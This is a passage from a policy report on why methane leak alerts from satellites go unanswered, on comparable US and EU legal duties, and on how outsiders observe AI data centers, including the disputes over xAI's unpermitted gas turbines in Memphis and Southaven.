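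The larger weakness is that the end of a release explains why an operator made no repair much better than it explains why the operator didn't reply. An operator with a permit could clear itself by filling in a form. It may see no point in doing so, but in that case it is silent because nobody requires an answer.

### Officials and crews lack the means

UNEP plans to raise the response rate partly by building countries' capacity to interpret and respond to alerts, which implies that some recipients don't know what to do with them. According to the IEA, officials may also have no accurate record of the facilities in their country or who operates them. National oil companies face similar obstacles, and the IEA's *Advancing Methane Emissions Reductions by National Oil Companies* recommends that they use the technical help, training and finance available from international programmes.

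A country can answer alerts without much equipment, as Yemen does. By UNEP's count, Yemen's focal point at the national oil company SEPOC answers every alert, and it does so without methane detectors. UNEP supplies the coordinates, and SEPOC sends people to look. In July 2025 they traced a plume at an offshore facility in Mawza to an attempt to revive a low-pressure well, and shut the well two days later. SEPOC has also closed fields temporarily when repairs failed.

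Yemen lacks the means to finish the repairs. SEPOC has replaced more than 50 leaking valves at one persistent source, but many others still leak, and it may need outside help to replace them. So a shortage of equipment and money can keep a leak going without preventing a reply.

Some governments may leave alerts unanswered because they lack staff time. The ten countries with response rates of at least 80 per cent have at most about 240 of the 1,500 notified sources, or 16 per cent. That is an average of about 24 each since MARS began, few enough for one official to handle alongside other work. Turkmenistan would have about 750 if it has half of the total. In the sample of notified plumes from January 2024 to February 2026, it averaged 53 plumes a month.

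An office that can follow the IEA's five-step procedure for two dozen sources could easily fall behind with several hundred. This would help explain why Turkmenistan has repaired some leaks within days but left most alerts unanswered.

The caseload argument is an inference, since neither UNEP nor the IEA reports how many people handle alerts in each country. It also has limits, because Turkmengaz can investigate several leaks in the same field with one crew, and a gas-exporting state can presumably afford a few more officials. If the state hasn't hired them, the shortage partly reflects its priorities.

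### Repair is slow or doesn't pay

The persistent offshore source in the Gulf of Mexico shows how long a repair can take after the recipient has engaged with an alert. MARS alerts prompted the Mexican authorities to investigate it, but by October 2025 Pemex had got no further than a pre-feasibility study of the upgrade. Sustainability Online lists Mexico among the countries with newly mitigated sources in November 2026, but doesn't specify whether this source was one of them.

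The second source is the platform with the faulty flare in the Gulf of Thailand, in an area that Malaysia and Thailand exploit jointly. The two OGMP 2.0 members that own the operating company raised the problem with it, but the work was not due to finish until 2026.

In both cases, major leaks continued long after the first alert, but the recipients did reply. Mexico's response rate is close to 100 per cent, according to the IEA. UNEP counts a reply as a response if it includes details of the event, whether the company has replaced a valve or is still studying an upgrade. Slow repairs therefore help explain why so few sources count as mitigated, but not why so few recipients reply.

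Captured gas can cover the cost of capturing it only if someone can sell it. An operator with no pipeline to a buyer earns nothing extra by keeping a flare lit. AAdeAA lists missing infrastructure, poor market conditions and weak regulation among the reasons companies flare gas. In Argentina, the volume flared rose by about 60 per cent between 2013 and 2023.

Even a cheap repair programme may cost a company more than it earns. *Methane Abatement in Argentina's Oil and Gas Sector* (2026), a study by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, estimates that leak detection and repair could avoid 188,000 tonnes of methane in Argentina at about 96 dollars a tonne. Measured by methane's warming effect over 20 years, that is about 1.20 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is very cheap for climate policy. But a company that gets no credit for the climate benefit would still pay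 about 96 dollars for each tonne of methane avoided, and no national rule in Argentina requires it to do so.

Many of the leaks in MARS alerts can be fixed without such a programme. IntelliNews reported that UNEP's executive director said in 2024 that some repairs amounted to "screwing bolts tighter". The Kazakh crew that found its leak with soap foam needed one new valve. Even when the repair is that small, an operator may have no incentive to reply to the alert.

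### An answer can be riskier than silence

A company that completes the feedback form states in writing that its equipment released methane, what went wrong and whether it already knew. IMEO keeps the form confidential from the public, but this doesn't protect the company from its own government, which normally forwards the form and may also issue the company's permits and inspect its sites. If the company doesn't respond, the public record shows that IMEO received no feedback, which may be the only consequence where national law adds no penalty.

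An operator with something to hide would have reason to stay silent, and a government might prefer not to confirm a large leak that is missing from its official emission figures. The IEA seems to take the concern about operators seriously, since it recommends confidentiality so that they are not "reticent" to file the form. But the agency's advice doesn't show that operators leave alerts unanswered for this reason, and no company appears to have admitted doing so.

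The Neuquén operator's case shows the risk of replying. An inspection contradicted its account, and it then had ten days to change its equipment. Ignoring the alert would also have been risky, because the province punishes companies that fail to report a release. Staying silent gives a company little protection where regulators can inspect the site anyway.

Some companies have also responded to alerts when the answer was unflattering. The owners of the platform in the Gulf of Thailand gave information about a flare they had not yet fixed. But they had already committed to better reporting by joining OGMP 2.0, so they were probably more willing than most companies to respond.

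IMEO has found that most replies concern harmless or permitted releases. This could be because fear of admitting fault keeps many operators quiet, or because most releases really are permitted. Random inspections of unanswered sources could distinguish between these explanations by showing whether those sites had more faults than the ones with replies.

### Conflict, politics and disputed data

The known cases don't suggest that war and crime explain many of the unanswered alerts, though both can make a site dangerous to visit. Yemen has been in a civil war since 2014, but it answers its alerts. According to UNEP, operators in Nigeria investigated two emission events after an alert, found that vandals and other outsiders had damaged a wellhead, and repaired it.

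International politics is another possible reason. In 2024 IntelliNews suggested that large sources in Turkmenistan, Kazakhstan and Iran would be fairly cheap and easy to deal with if obstacles to international cooperation disappeared. By October 2025 Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan both had focal points and had repaired leaks after alerts, so any obstacles there didn't prevent all repairs. Iran and Russia had no focal points. Russia received only seven of the 2,776 notified plumes in the sample above, so even if it never replies for political reasons, the effect on the global response rate is tiny.

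The United States could matter much more because satellites detect so many large releases there. AAdeAA note that Congress revoked the federal charge on excess methane emissions in March 2025, which suggests that methane had become a lower priority. That doesn't show that officials stopped answering MARS, and Earthworks' figure of a 2 per cent response rate for the country is unconfirmed.

The oil industry has been more open about its doubts over the data than about its reasons for not replying to alerts. IOGP, an international association of oil and gas producers, stresses that no single database is accurate for all emissions. But it was referring to the IEA's methane estimates, and an error in a national total doesn't justify dismissing a photograph of a plume above a particular plant.

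OGCI's guide, which deals with individual alerts, is the closest thing to a list of recipients' own complaints. In it, OGCI warns companies that a notice can arrive months or even years after the event, when there may be little left to investigate. That warning also covers alerts from other organisations, whereas MARS alerts usually arrive within a week. The reported emission rate can also exceed a well's entire gas production, although this may make sense once the company allows for the margin of error.

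A company that believes IMEO has the wrong site or an impossible emission rate has good reason to say so, and normally would. OGCI's procedure also calls for the company to prepare a response even when it finds no connection with its own facilities. Doubts about accuracy could lead a manager to put an alert aside, but they are a poor explanation for why IMEO has heard nothing about hundreds of sources.

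### Whether inaction is a choice

Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, gave a simpler explanation in July 2026. Now that satellites can show methane releases in near real time, she said, "inaction is not an oversight – it is a choice", according to Global Issues. Her explanation assumes that the alert reached someone who could act on it, which is doubtful for the 14 countries without a focal point. Their response rate is 2 per cent, so failed delivery is one of the better-supported explanations, but these countries are unlikely to have most of the unanswered sources.

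The evidence for the other explanations depends on whether the question is why nobody replied or why nobody stopped the emissions:

| Explanation | As a reason for no reply | As a reason for no repair |
|---|---|---|
| No power over the operator | Plausible, but not where the state runs the industry | Supported by Neuquén |
| Release already over | Weak, since a reply would be easy | Well supported for answered alerts, unknown for the rest |
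| Lack of means | Plausible where officials face hundreds of cases | Supported by Yemen's remaining valves |
| Slow or unprofitable repair | Weak, since both offshore cases had replies | Well supported |
| Fear of admitting fault | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Conflict or politics | Conjecture for most countries | Possible at individual sites |
| Disputed data | Weak | Weak |

Andersen's charge is least fair to recipients such as Pemex and SEPOC, which replied and then ran into technical or financial limits. The charge is more convincing against a government that has a focal point, controls the operator and still doesn't reply. Turkmenistan largely fits that description, although its caseload partly excuses it and UNEP says the country is answering more often.

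Even there, "choice" may suggest a firmer decision than anyone has made. UNEP attributes the rise in responses during 2025 partly to more contact between governments, IMEO and its partners. The oil industry's own satellite campaign, which covered sites in Iraq, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Egypt, also relied on contact. After more than 530 satellite observations in 2022 and 2023, OGCI approached operators directly to confirm the sources of the methane it had detected (OGCI, 2026). Recipients who answer after a phone call or a training course could probably have answered the first email. They had given the alert low priority rather than refused to act, and they faced no consequences for leaving it unanswered.

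## Methane laws that require someone to act on an outside detection

A government that ignores a MARS alert breaks no international rule, but the United States and the European Union have imposed legal duties on methane emitters. The US rule gave operators 15 days to investigate an outside detection and report back, but the government suspended it after it had been in use for about six months. The European law requires companies inside the EU to repair leaks and puts pressure on foreign producers through the companies that buy their fuel.

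### How the US Super Emitter Program works

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Super Emitter Program in a rule on oil and gas emissions that it published in March 2024. The program covers releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour at or near an oil or gas facility. By comparison, about three quarters of the events MARS has observed exceeded 1,500 kilograms an hour.

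EPA leaves the search to outside organisations. An organisation that wants to take part applies for certification and has to use technology that EPA has approved, which can be on a satellite, an aircraft or a vehicle. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* sets out what happens after a detection:

1. The certified organisation has 15 calendar days to notify EPA.
2. EPA checks the notification, gives it a number, sends it to the owner or operator, and publishes it without the company's name.
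3. The operator must start investigating within five calendar days of hearing from EPA.
4. The operator must finish the investigation and report its findings within 15 days.
5. If the release is still going on at that point, the operator must later tell EPA when it ended, within five business days of the end.

EPA checks, among other things, whether the rate exceeds the threshold, according to its *Super Emitter Program Form Logic*. EPA forwards a complete notification unless it is reasonably certain that the notification contains an error. An operator that disagrees can claim a "demonstrable error" and attach evidence, and EPA then marks the event as disputed on its public map.

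Where possible, the notifier must also name the owner or operator of any oil or gas facility within 50 metres of the detection. EPA expects notifiers to find these names in commercial and public databases, such as state records. IMEO has no such records for much of the world.

Suppose an aircraft records a plume on 1 March and the notifier uses its full 15 days. If EPA forwards the notification at once, on 16 March, the investigation must begin by 21 March and the report is due on 31 March, 30 days after the detection. The IEA's non-binding timetable allows about as long for an urgent MARS alert. A release at the threshold of 100 kilograms an hour would emit 72 tonnes in that time. The published steps set no deadline for EPA's review, so a slow review would add to the delay.

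Most of these duties concern information. The operator has to repair a leak only if certain other EPA standards cover it. If the release is still under way when the report is due, the operator must briefly describe its plan to end it and give a target date, according to the rule text in J. J. Keller's *What standards apply to super emitter events*. The operator chooses the date, so it could comply fully while the leak continued. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* reasonably calls the scheme a "detect and notify program". Its requirements are close to what UNEP counts as a response.

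The operator must also sign a statement certifying the information, so a false explanation is riskier than one on MARS's feedback form. An operator that misses the deadline breaks a rule under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, and risks civil penalties. EPA normally adds the company's name to the public entry once the operator has confirmed it, but after a missed deadline, EPA intends to publish the name it reasonably believes to be right.

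The duty to investigate applied directly only to facilities under EPA's standards for new, rebuilt and modified sources. For older facilities, EPA wrote guidelines that states had to turn into their own plans. Until a state had done so, the operator of an older well might receive a notification without having to investigate it.

### A short record

EPA certified its first notifier, Carbon Mapper, around the start of 2025. On 9 and 10 January 2025, Carbon Mapper surveyed the area around Bakersfield, California, from the air and reported seven super-emitter events, according to Qube's *Don’t Let Third Parties Call Out Your Super Emitters*. Qube, which sells continuous monitoring equipment, mentioned the survey to persuade operators to find their own leaks first. If operators followed that reasoning, the program could have reduced emissions at sites that never received a notification.

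EPA suspended the program on 31 July 2025, less than seven months after those flights. Its *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer* still maps the earlier events, along with the operators' reports. Even if every operator replied, these records would be a poor test of the duty to respond, because they cover only a few months and the companies around Bakersfield already had to follow California's own methane rules. A reply filed under a legal deadline also does not show whether the leak ended sooner than it would have without the notification.

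### Suspension and proposed repeal

An interim rule suspended the program by moving its future implementation to 22 January 2027. Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and nine other groups challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on the day it appeared. EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025), the final rule on the extensions, issued that December, kept the 2027 date.

After delaying the program, EPA proposed to abolish it. On 7 October 2026 its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told the New Mexico Oil and Gas Association that a proposal was days away. EPA (2026) argued that the program was "not effective" and that the Clean Air Act did not make it necessary. The formal proposal followed on 27 October and would also end the requirement for states to include a similar program in their plans for older facilities.

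President Trump said his administration was "terminating" the methane rule, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026), but at that stage EPA had only proposed to change it. The agency held hearings on 16 and 17 November, according to its *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*, and the public can comment until 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

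The comment period ends 35 days before 22 January. Major US rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so the repeal is very unlikely to be in force by then. Unless EPA extends the suspension again, the program will formally resume. It would achieve little if EPA were slow to forward notifications, because an operator's deadlines start only when EPA contacts it.

EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives three reasons for the repeal: legal concerns that it does not specify, doubts about whether the program is necessary, and the claim that other practices already give operators timely information about large leaks. The third reason is the most substantial, since many companies run their own surveys and some buy satellite data. But the same proposal would ease the rules on monitoring whether a flare is lit, which is one way operators learn that a flare has gone out. Nobody can judge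 the claim that the program doesn't work, because EPA stopped it too early.

The reported savings don't show what the program itself costs. Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the saving from ending the program at 45 billion dollars a year. EPA also gives 45 billion, but doesn't describe it as annual and applies it to a package of changes that also covers low-producing wells, flaring and control equipment. The agency puts the cost of the entire 2024 rule at 18 billion dollars, so it apparently expects to save more by revising the rule than the rule cost. The two figures presumably use different periods or baselines. Neither isolates the cost of answering a notification, which for most operators would involve a site visit and a form.

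Environmental groups object to the plan. The Sierra Club called it a "giveaway to fossil fuel executives". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC 2026) argued that all but the worst companies were already complying with the methane standards. If so, the standards place little burden on those companies, though they also change less. *‘And Not Much More’*, by the watchdog group Fieldnotes, accuses oil companies of working with the administration to keep up a "pretense of regulation" while removing the provisions that have force.

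Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* points out that satellites, aircraft and ground sensors will go on finding leaks when the duty to act on them ends, and warns of a growing gap between what people measure and what they act on. A Carbon Mapper detection would then have much the same standing as a MARS alert for an American operator without a state rule to follow.

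### New Mexico's plan for a state program

New Mexico is trying to create its own super-emitter program, and the state's Environmental Improvement Board scheduled a hearing on the proposal for 1 to 8 December 2026. *New Mexico bucks Trump administration's plans to ease methane rules* (2026), from the local radio station KSFR, presents the state's position as a break with federal policy. The program has no results yet, but the campaign for it has produced evidence on how well the existing duties work.

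Oil and gas companies in New Mexico already have to report excess emissions to the state. The campaign groups Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project compared those reports with public satellite observations from January 2025 to April 2026. They linked 166 super-emitter events to 121 facilities in the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, a large oil region that extends into Texas. About a third of the plumes exceeded 500 kilograms an hour. Compressor stations, gas plants and pipelines accounted for 105 of the events.

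According to *New Mexico Super Emitter Program Would Hold Oil & Gas Accountable* (Ceballos, 2026), only 2 per cent of the plumes at facilities with a permit matched an excess emissions report, which is at most about three of the 166 plumes. Among facilities that file monthly venting and flaring figures, 10 per cent had recorded a significant event on the day of the plume, and 47 per cent reported no venting for the entire month.

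Earthworks wants the state to adopt the program, and its comparison doesn't prove that companies broke the law in the other 98 per cent of cases. A permit may allow some large releases. A company may classify an accidental leak as something other than venting, or may never have noticed it. But these explanations are all hard to reconcile with EPA's claim that operators already get the information they need. Either many companies didn't know about plumes large enough to see from orbit, or they knew and the state's rules didn't get them to report it.

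The finding also complicates the case for legal duties. New Mexico's operators had to report emissions to a regulator, yet the satellite observations seldom matched anything in the state's files. Companies can easily neglect a duty to notice and declare their own emissions if nobody compares their declarations with outside data. Under a super-emitter program, the company would learn that the regulator already has the detection.

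### The EU Methane Regulation

The EU's Regulation 2024/1787, which entered into force in August 2024, covers methane from oil, gas and coal. It applies in every member state without needing a national law. For companies inside the EU, it goes further than the American program because it sets deadlines for the repair itself. Operators must survey their equipment for leaks. When they find one above a set size, they must attempt a repair within five days and complete it within 30, unless that would be unsafe or technically impossible.

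Those deadlines follow from the operator's own surveys, so a satellite image alone doesn't trigger them, though it can lead a regulator to ask why a survey missed the source. The Regulation also bans routine flaring and most venting, which removes one of the most common explanations in MARS feedback, that a release was planned and legal.

Most of the large sources that satellites find are outside the EU, where its inspectors have no authority. One way the Regulation addresses these sources is through two instruments that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to set up in 2026. A public monitoring tool uses satellite data to show the size, location and recurrence of large releases anywhere in the world. A rapid reaction mechanism lets the Commission contact the country concerned and ask what it is doing about the leak.

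That request is very similar to a MARS alert. A government in Central Asia or North Africa has no more legal duty to answer the Commission than to answer UNEP, but it may take the Commission more seriously because the EU is a large customer for its gas.

The other route runs through importers, over which the EU does have power. As adopted, the Regulation phases in their duties:

| From | Duty of the importer |
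|---|---|
| 2025 | Report each year where the fuel comes from and how its producer monitors methane |
| January 2027 | Show that fuel under contracts made or renewed since August 2024 comes from producers whose monitoring is equivalent to the EU's |
| August 2028 | Report the methane intensity of the fuel's production |
| August 2030 | Keep fuel under new or renewed contracts below a maximum intensity, which the Commission has still to set under the Regulation |

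For contracts signed before August 2024, importers need only make reasonable efforts to meet the 2027 requirement. A producer can meet much of that requirement by reporting at Level 5 of OGMP 2.0, the highest level of UNEP's voluntary scheme, if an independent verifier confirms the figures. European buyers can therefore make Level 5 reporting a condition of sale.

National authorities enforce the Regulation and can fine a company up to 20 per cent of its annual turnover, far more than most leaks would cost to repair. But the importer's duty in 2027 concerns monitoring, so a foreign producer could measure a leaking pipeline accurately, report it at Level 5 and leave it leaking without putting its buyer in breach. Only the later limit on methane intensity would restrict the emissions themselves, and one leak might hardly affect a large producer's average.

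The import rules have met resistance too. Gas exporters, especially in the United States, complained that a single cargo can contain gas from thousands of wells, which makes it hard to prove how each producer monitors its emissions. In December 2025 the Commission responded with simpler ways to comply, including certificates from independent verifiers and a system for assigning volumes of gas to particular producers. The duty stayed in the law, but the link between a cargo and the wells it came from became weaker. Fieldnotes counts the weakening of international standards as part of the industry's campaign.

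### The three systems compared

The EU Regulation needs two columns because the duties inside the EU and those on imports fall on different companies:

| | MARS | US Super Emitter Program | EU, domestic operators | EU, imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects | IMEO, from satellite data | Certified outside organisations | Mainly the operator | The Commission's satellite tool |
| Who hears about it | The government, and OGMP 2.0 members | The operator, through EPA | The national authority | The producing country's government |
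| Who must act | Nobody, unless national law adds a duty | The operator | The operator | The importer, on proof of monitoring |
| Deadline | None that binds | Start in 5 days, report in 15 | Attempt repair in 5 days, finish in 30 | Yearly, with stricter duties from 2027 |
| Penalty | None | Civil penalties and public naming | Fines up to 20 per cent of turnover | Fines up to 20 per cent of turnover |
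| Result | 13 per cent response rate, 46 sources mitigated | Suspended after about half a year | Leak surveys since 2025 | Main duties not yet in force |

None of the laws compared here combines an outside detection with a fixed date for repairing the leak. The American rule connects the detection to a named operator but lets the operator choose the repair date, while the European rule fixes the date but relies on the operator to find the leak. A law that combined outside detection with a fixed date would resemble Neuquén's ten-day order after a MARS alert.

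MARS is also the only one of these systems with a published response rate over several years, and that rate would not be directly comparable with one from the US program. A US notification can concern a leak of 100 kilograms an hour, which is too small for most of the satellites behind MARS alerts to detect, and it goes straight to a company that the regulator can usually identify. A higher response rate in the United States could therefore reflect notifications reaching the right company as much as the threat of a penalty.

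### Whether a duty changes what companies do

The best statistical evidence comes from an earlier American rollback, in August 2020, when the first Trump administration removed federal requirements for oil and gas companies to detect and repair methane leaks. *Rapid Increases in Methane Concentrations Following August 2020 Suspension* (Du, Ru and Almond, 2024) looks for an effect by combining methane readings from the satellite instrument TROPOMI with the locations of nearly 1.2 million wells, 478 processing plants and 1,367 compressor stations.

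Methane was already rising worldwide, so a simple comparison of before and after would have blamed the rollback for too much. The average near oil and gas sites in fact rose from 1,860.3 to 1,876.5 parts per billion. The researchers instead asked how much more methane rose after 13 August in 2020 than it had after the same date in 2019:

Effect = (after 2020 − before 2020) − (after 2019 − before 2019)

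After controlling for season and location, the paper found that methane concentrations increased by 4 to 5 parts per billion. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the total, but nearly all the methane above an oilfield would be there anyway, so even a large change in emissions can change the concentration only slightly. In the places that were most polluted before the rollback, the increase was 6 to 7 parts per billion.

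A second test compared very large plumes from the oil and gas sector with those from the coal industry, which kept its rules. The two sectors had followed similar trends until the rollback. Afterward, oil and gas had 0.12 to 0.15 more of these plumes a day relative to coal, or roughly one extra a week. The average before the rollback had been 0.09 a day.

Du and colleagues conclude that the value of gas isn't enough to make companies control methane adequately. That fits the slow repair of leaks that MARS had reported. But the study's timing is a serious problem, because the pandemic cut oil and gas production sharply in spring 2020, and companies were restarting wells in the same months that the rules changed. Coal went through a different slump and recovery, so it may not show what would have happened in oil and gas without the rule change.

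The federal standards applied to new and modified facilities, but the study counts every well, including many old ones that the rule had probably never covered. The speed of the change is also surprising, because equipment doesn't start to leak just because a regulation has lapsed, although managers can immediately cancel inspections or vent gas more freely. However, the result held when the researchers repeated the analysis without areas near landfills and large livestock farms. The study makes it likely that a general duty to find and fix leaks reduces emissions, but doesn't give a reliable figure for the reduction.

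The evidence from 2020 is less useful for judging a duty to respond to outside detections, because the companies lost an obligation to look for leaks themselves and nobody was sending them satellite detections with a deadline attached. Evidence about a duty to respond comes mostly from individual cases, and it is mixed. The operator in Neuquén replied under legal pressure, while Yemen's national oil company replies without it.

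Spark Climate Solutions regards comparisons between places with different rules as the clearest evidence that regulation works. The Permian Basin is an obvious candidate because it spans Texas and New Mexico. If New Mexico adopts its program and Texas doesn't, researchers could measure how long large plumes last in each state's part of the basin, before and after the rule begins. They would need to allow for differences in well age, the number of pipelines and the companies involved. Measuring the change over time on each side would be more informative than comparing the two states once.

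The American suspension allows another test, because satellites and aircraft kept observing US oilfields after the duty to respond lapsed in July 2025. If the duty had shortened leaks, those at newer facilities should have started to last longer, while those at older facilities outside the rule should have changed little. But the program had barely started, and many operators may not have changed their routines for a rule they expected the new administration to withdraw.

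A legal duty to respond should raise the response rate more than the repair rate. Filling in a form within 15 days takes little effort, and a company that can avoid a penalty by doing so usually will. Repairs depend on whether the law also prohibits the release and sets a deadline for ending it, and on whether an inspector checks.

### How easily governments remove a duty

US methane rules for oil and gas have changed with the party in power:

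- **August 2020:** The first Trump administration removes the Obama-era requirements.
- **June 2021:** Congress completes its reversal of that decision.
- **March 2024:** The Biden administration publishes stricter standards, including the Super Emitter Program.
- **July 2025:** The second Trump administration suspends the program.
- **October 2026:** EPA proposes to abolish it.

An operator deciding whether to hire an inspection crew or replace an old flare has to plan further ahead than the gap between most of these dates, so it may reasonably wait to see whether the rule survives. Industry opinion varies. EPA now reports hearing from "all oil and natural gas producers" that the 2024 standards were unworkable, but Du and colleagues note that in 2020 Exxon, Shell and BP opposed the removal of the earlier rules.

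The EU Regulation is harder to reverse than the American program. The Commission needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Regulation, while EPA could suspend its program first and take comments afterwards. But the Commission can still weaken the requirements on importers by accepting easier forms of proof, and national authorities can be slow to impose fines.

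State rules can still require operators to act on an outside detection when the federal requirement lapses. New Mexico's rule would apply only within the state, so an operator a few miles away in Texas could receive the same satellite image and face no deadline for acting on it.

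## Who would have to act on an outside observation of an AI data center

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States don't require anyone to investigate just because an outsider sees that an AI data center is larger, or running harder, than its owner says. Pollution law gives outsiders more power, because they can sue a polluter when regulators won't act. Campaigners in Tennessee and Mississippi have spent more than two years using that law against the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers.

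### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest AI data centers. It combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements to estimate each site's power and computing capacity as construction proceeds. Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating how much power a building could use, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. The fans and chillers that remove this heat usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where analysts can count and measure them.

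They can then estimate its computing capacity. For example, a data center that uses 100 megawatts would hold about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training, the site could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in four days and California's threshold for a "frontier model", 10²⁶, in about 40 days.

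The image can't show whether the owner spent those 40 days using the chips to train one very large model, train many small ones, or answer customers' questions.

Thermal cameras reveal a little more about use because they show which machines are hot when the image is taken. They can expose a false claim that equipment is idle, as they did in Memphis.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus 1 data center in South Memphis in June 2024. (It is now part of SpaceX, which calls it SpaceXAI.) The company installed gas turbines to power the site. Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. In August the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the position that temporary turbines needed none, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024).

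Later that month the county's health officer received a letter, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), sent on behalf of four community and environmental groups. It warned of possible violations of the county code and noted that smog in Memphis had exceeded the federal limit for three straight years. Unlike many MARS alerts, the letter went directly to an office with power over the operator, but the county still let the turbines run.

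By the following spring, officials and campaigners disagreed even about how many turbines were running. Local officials claimed that only 15 were, but thermal images showed nearly all 35 running, according to the legal group that released them, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC, 2025). Willison (2025), citing the Guardian, puts the number emitting heat at 33.

The images disproved the officials' figure but couldn't show whether the turbines needed permits. Defenders of the turbines argued that a temporary source could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. SELC and its partners asked the county to order an emergency shutdown, fine xAI $25,000 a day and reject its pending permit application, according to Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines*.

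Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* reports that the county approved the permit instead. The permit covered 15 turbines, while images showed 24 on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. It also required xAI to keep operating records. Until then, residents had relied on occasional thermal images to learn how many turbines were running without modern pollution controls.

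The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed. The NAACP argued that the county had issued the wrong type of permit because it had ignored the turbines already running. In December 2025 the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned timeline of the dispute.

### The larger plant in Southaven

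By then xAI had built a second data center in Memphis, Colossus 2, and was powering it from Southaven, across the Mississippi state line. On 29 July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if they stayed for twelve months or less. The first three turbines arrived three days later.

The federal regulator, EPA, disagreed about turbines of this kind, reaffirming in a rule on 15 January 2026 that they need permits. Nearly two weeks later, the non-profit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven and found 15 of the 27 turbines running. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, calls this "a violation of the law".

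Neither regulator intervened. MDEQ told Floodlight that EPA's rule had not changed the turbines' status under state law. EPA declined to answer questions about the turbines and referred Floodlight to local authorities, although it says it generally acts when a state fails to.

Meanwhile, xAI kept adding turbines without telling the state in advance, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). MDEQ said that the company didn't have to. The arrival dates in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) show how the plant grew:

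| Date | Turbines on site | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | MDEQ accepts the exemption, and the first turbines arrive |
| Mid-January 2026 | 27 | EPA issues its rule |
| End of April 2026 | 43 | Floodlight publishes its images, and the NAACP sues |
| Mid-July 2026 | 69 | The NAACP asks for an injunction |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | Eleven turbines leave |

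Of the 69 turbines, 42 arrived after EPA's rule and Floodlight's flight. Whatever embarrassment the images caused, it didn't stop the expansion.

Documents were more useful than cameras for tracking the later growth in turbines. In July, regulators' emails revealed that xAI had 59, about twice as many as it had admitted to, according to Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026). A thermal image shows how many turbines are hot on one day, while the state's inventory gives each turbine's type, arrival date and expected output.

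The outputs in that inventory total about 1,700 megawatts. For estimating the power available to xAI's data centers, the inventory is probably better evidence than a satellite image. It became public through a dispute about air pollution.

The inventory is part of an agreement of 30 July 2026 between the state and MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that runs the plant. They agreed that operating the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules. MZX promised to bring in no more turbines, to retire each one by a set date and to report every two weeks on those it had shut down. The state let 13 turbines run past the original twelve months, until the end of 2026, because the permanent plant was late. Those turbines have better emission controls than most of the others. The last retirement date is 14 July 2027.

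By 31 August the company had removed 11 turbines, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (2026). The timetable required 11 removals by then.

### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP's notice of February 2026, published by Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing it, was also addressed to EPA, the state's governor and the head of MDEQ. Like the recipients of a MARS alert, they did not have to act. But the NAACP could sue once the 60 days had passed, and it did so in April.

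The NAACP's complaint concerned the first 27 turbines, which the NAACP said could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). At that rate, a year-long violation could cost $45 million. In May the NAACP also asked for an injunction to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued, as Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports.

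The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer all asked the court to dismiss the Southaven lawsuit against xAI, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Defense Department official argued that keeping xAI's Grok system running was a matter of national security.

On 19 October Judge Debra Brown refused, ruling that a government can block a citizen suit only by starting its own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently. EPA had brought no such case. Four days later, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), the Justice Department filed a new claim, arguing that the power to enforce federal law, including the choice not to enforce it, belongs to the executive branch.

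Brown rejected xAI's own request for dismissal on 30 October. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, which removes the basis for the exemption. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI otherwise but did not consider the court bound by that view. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the decision lets the case proceed and is not a finding that xAI broke the law.

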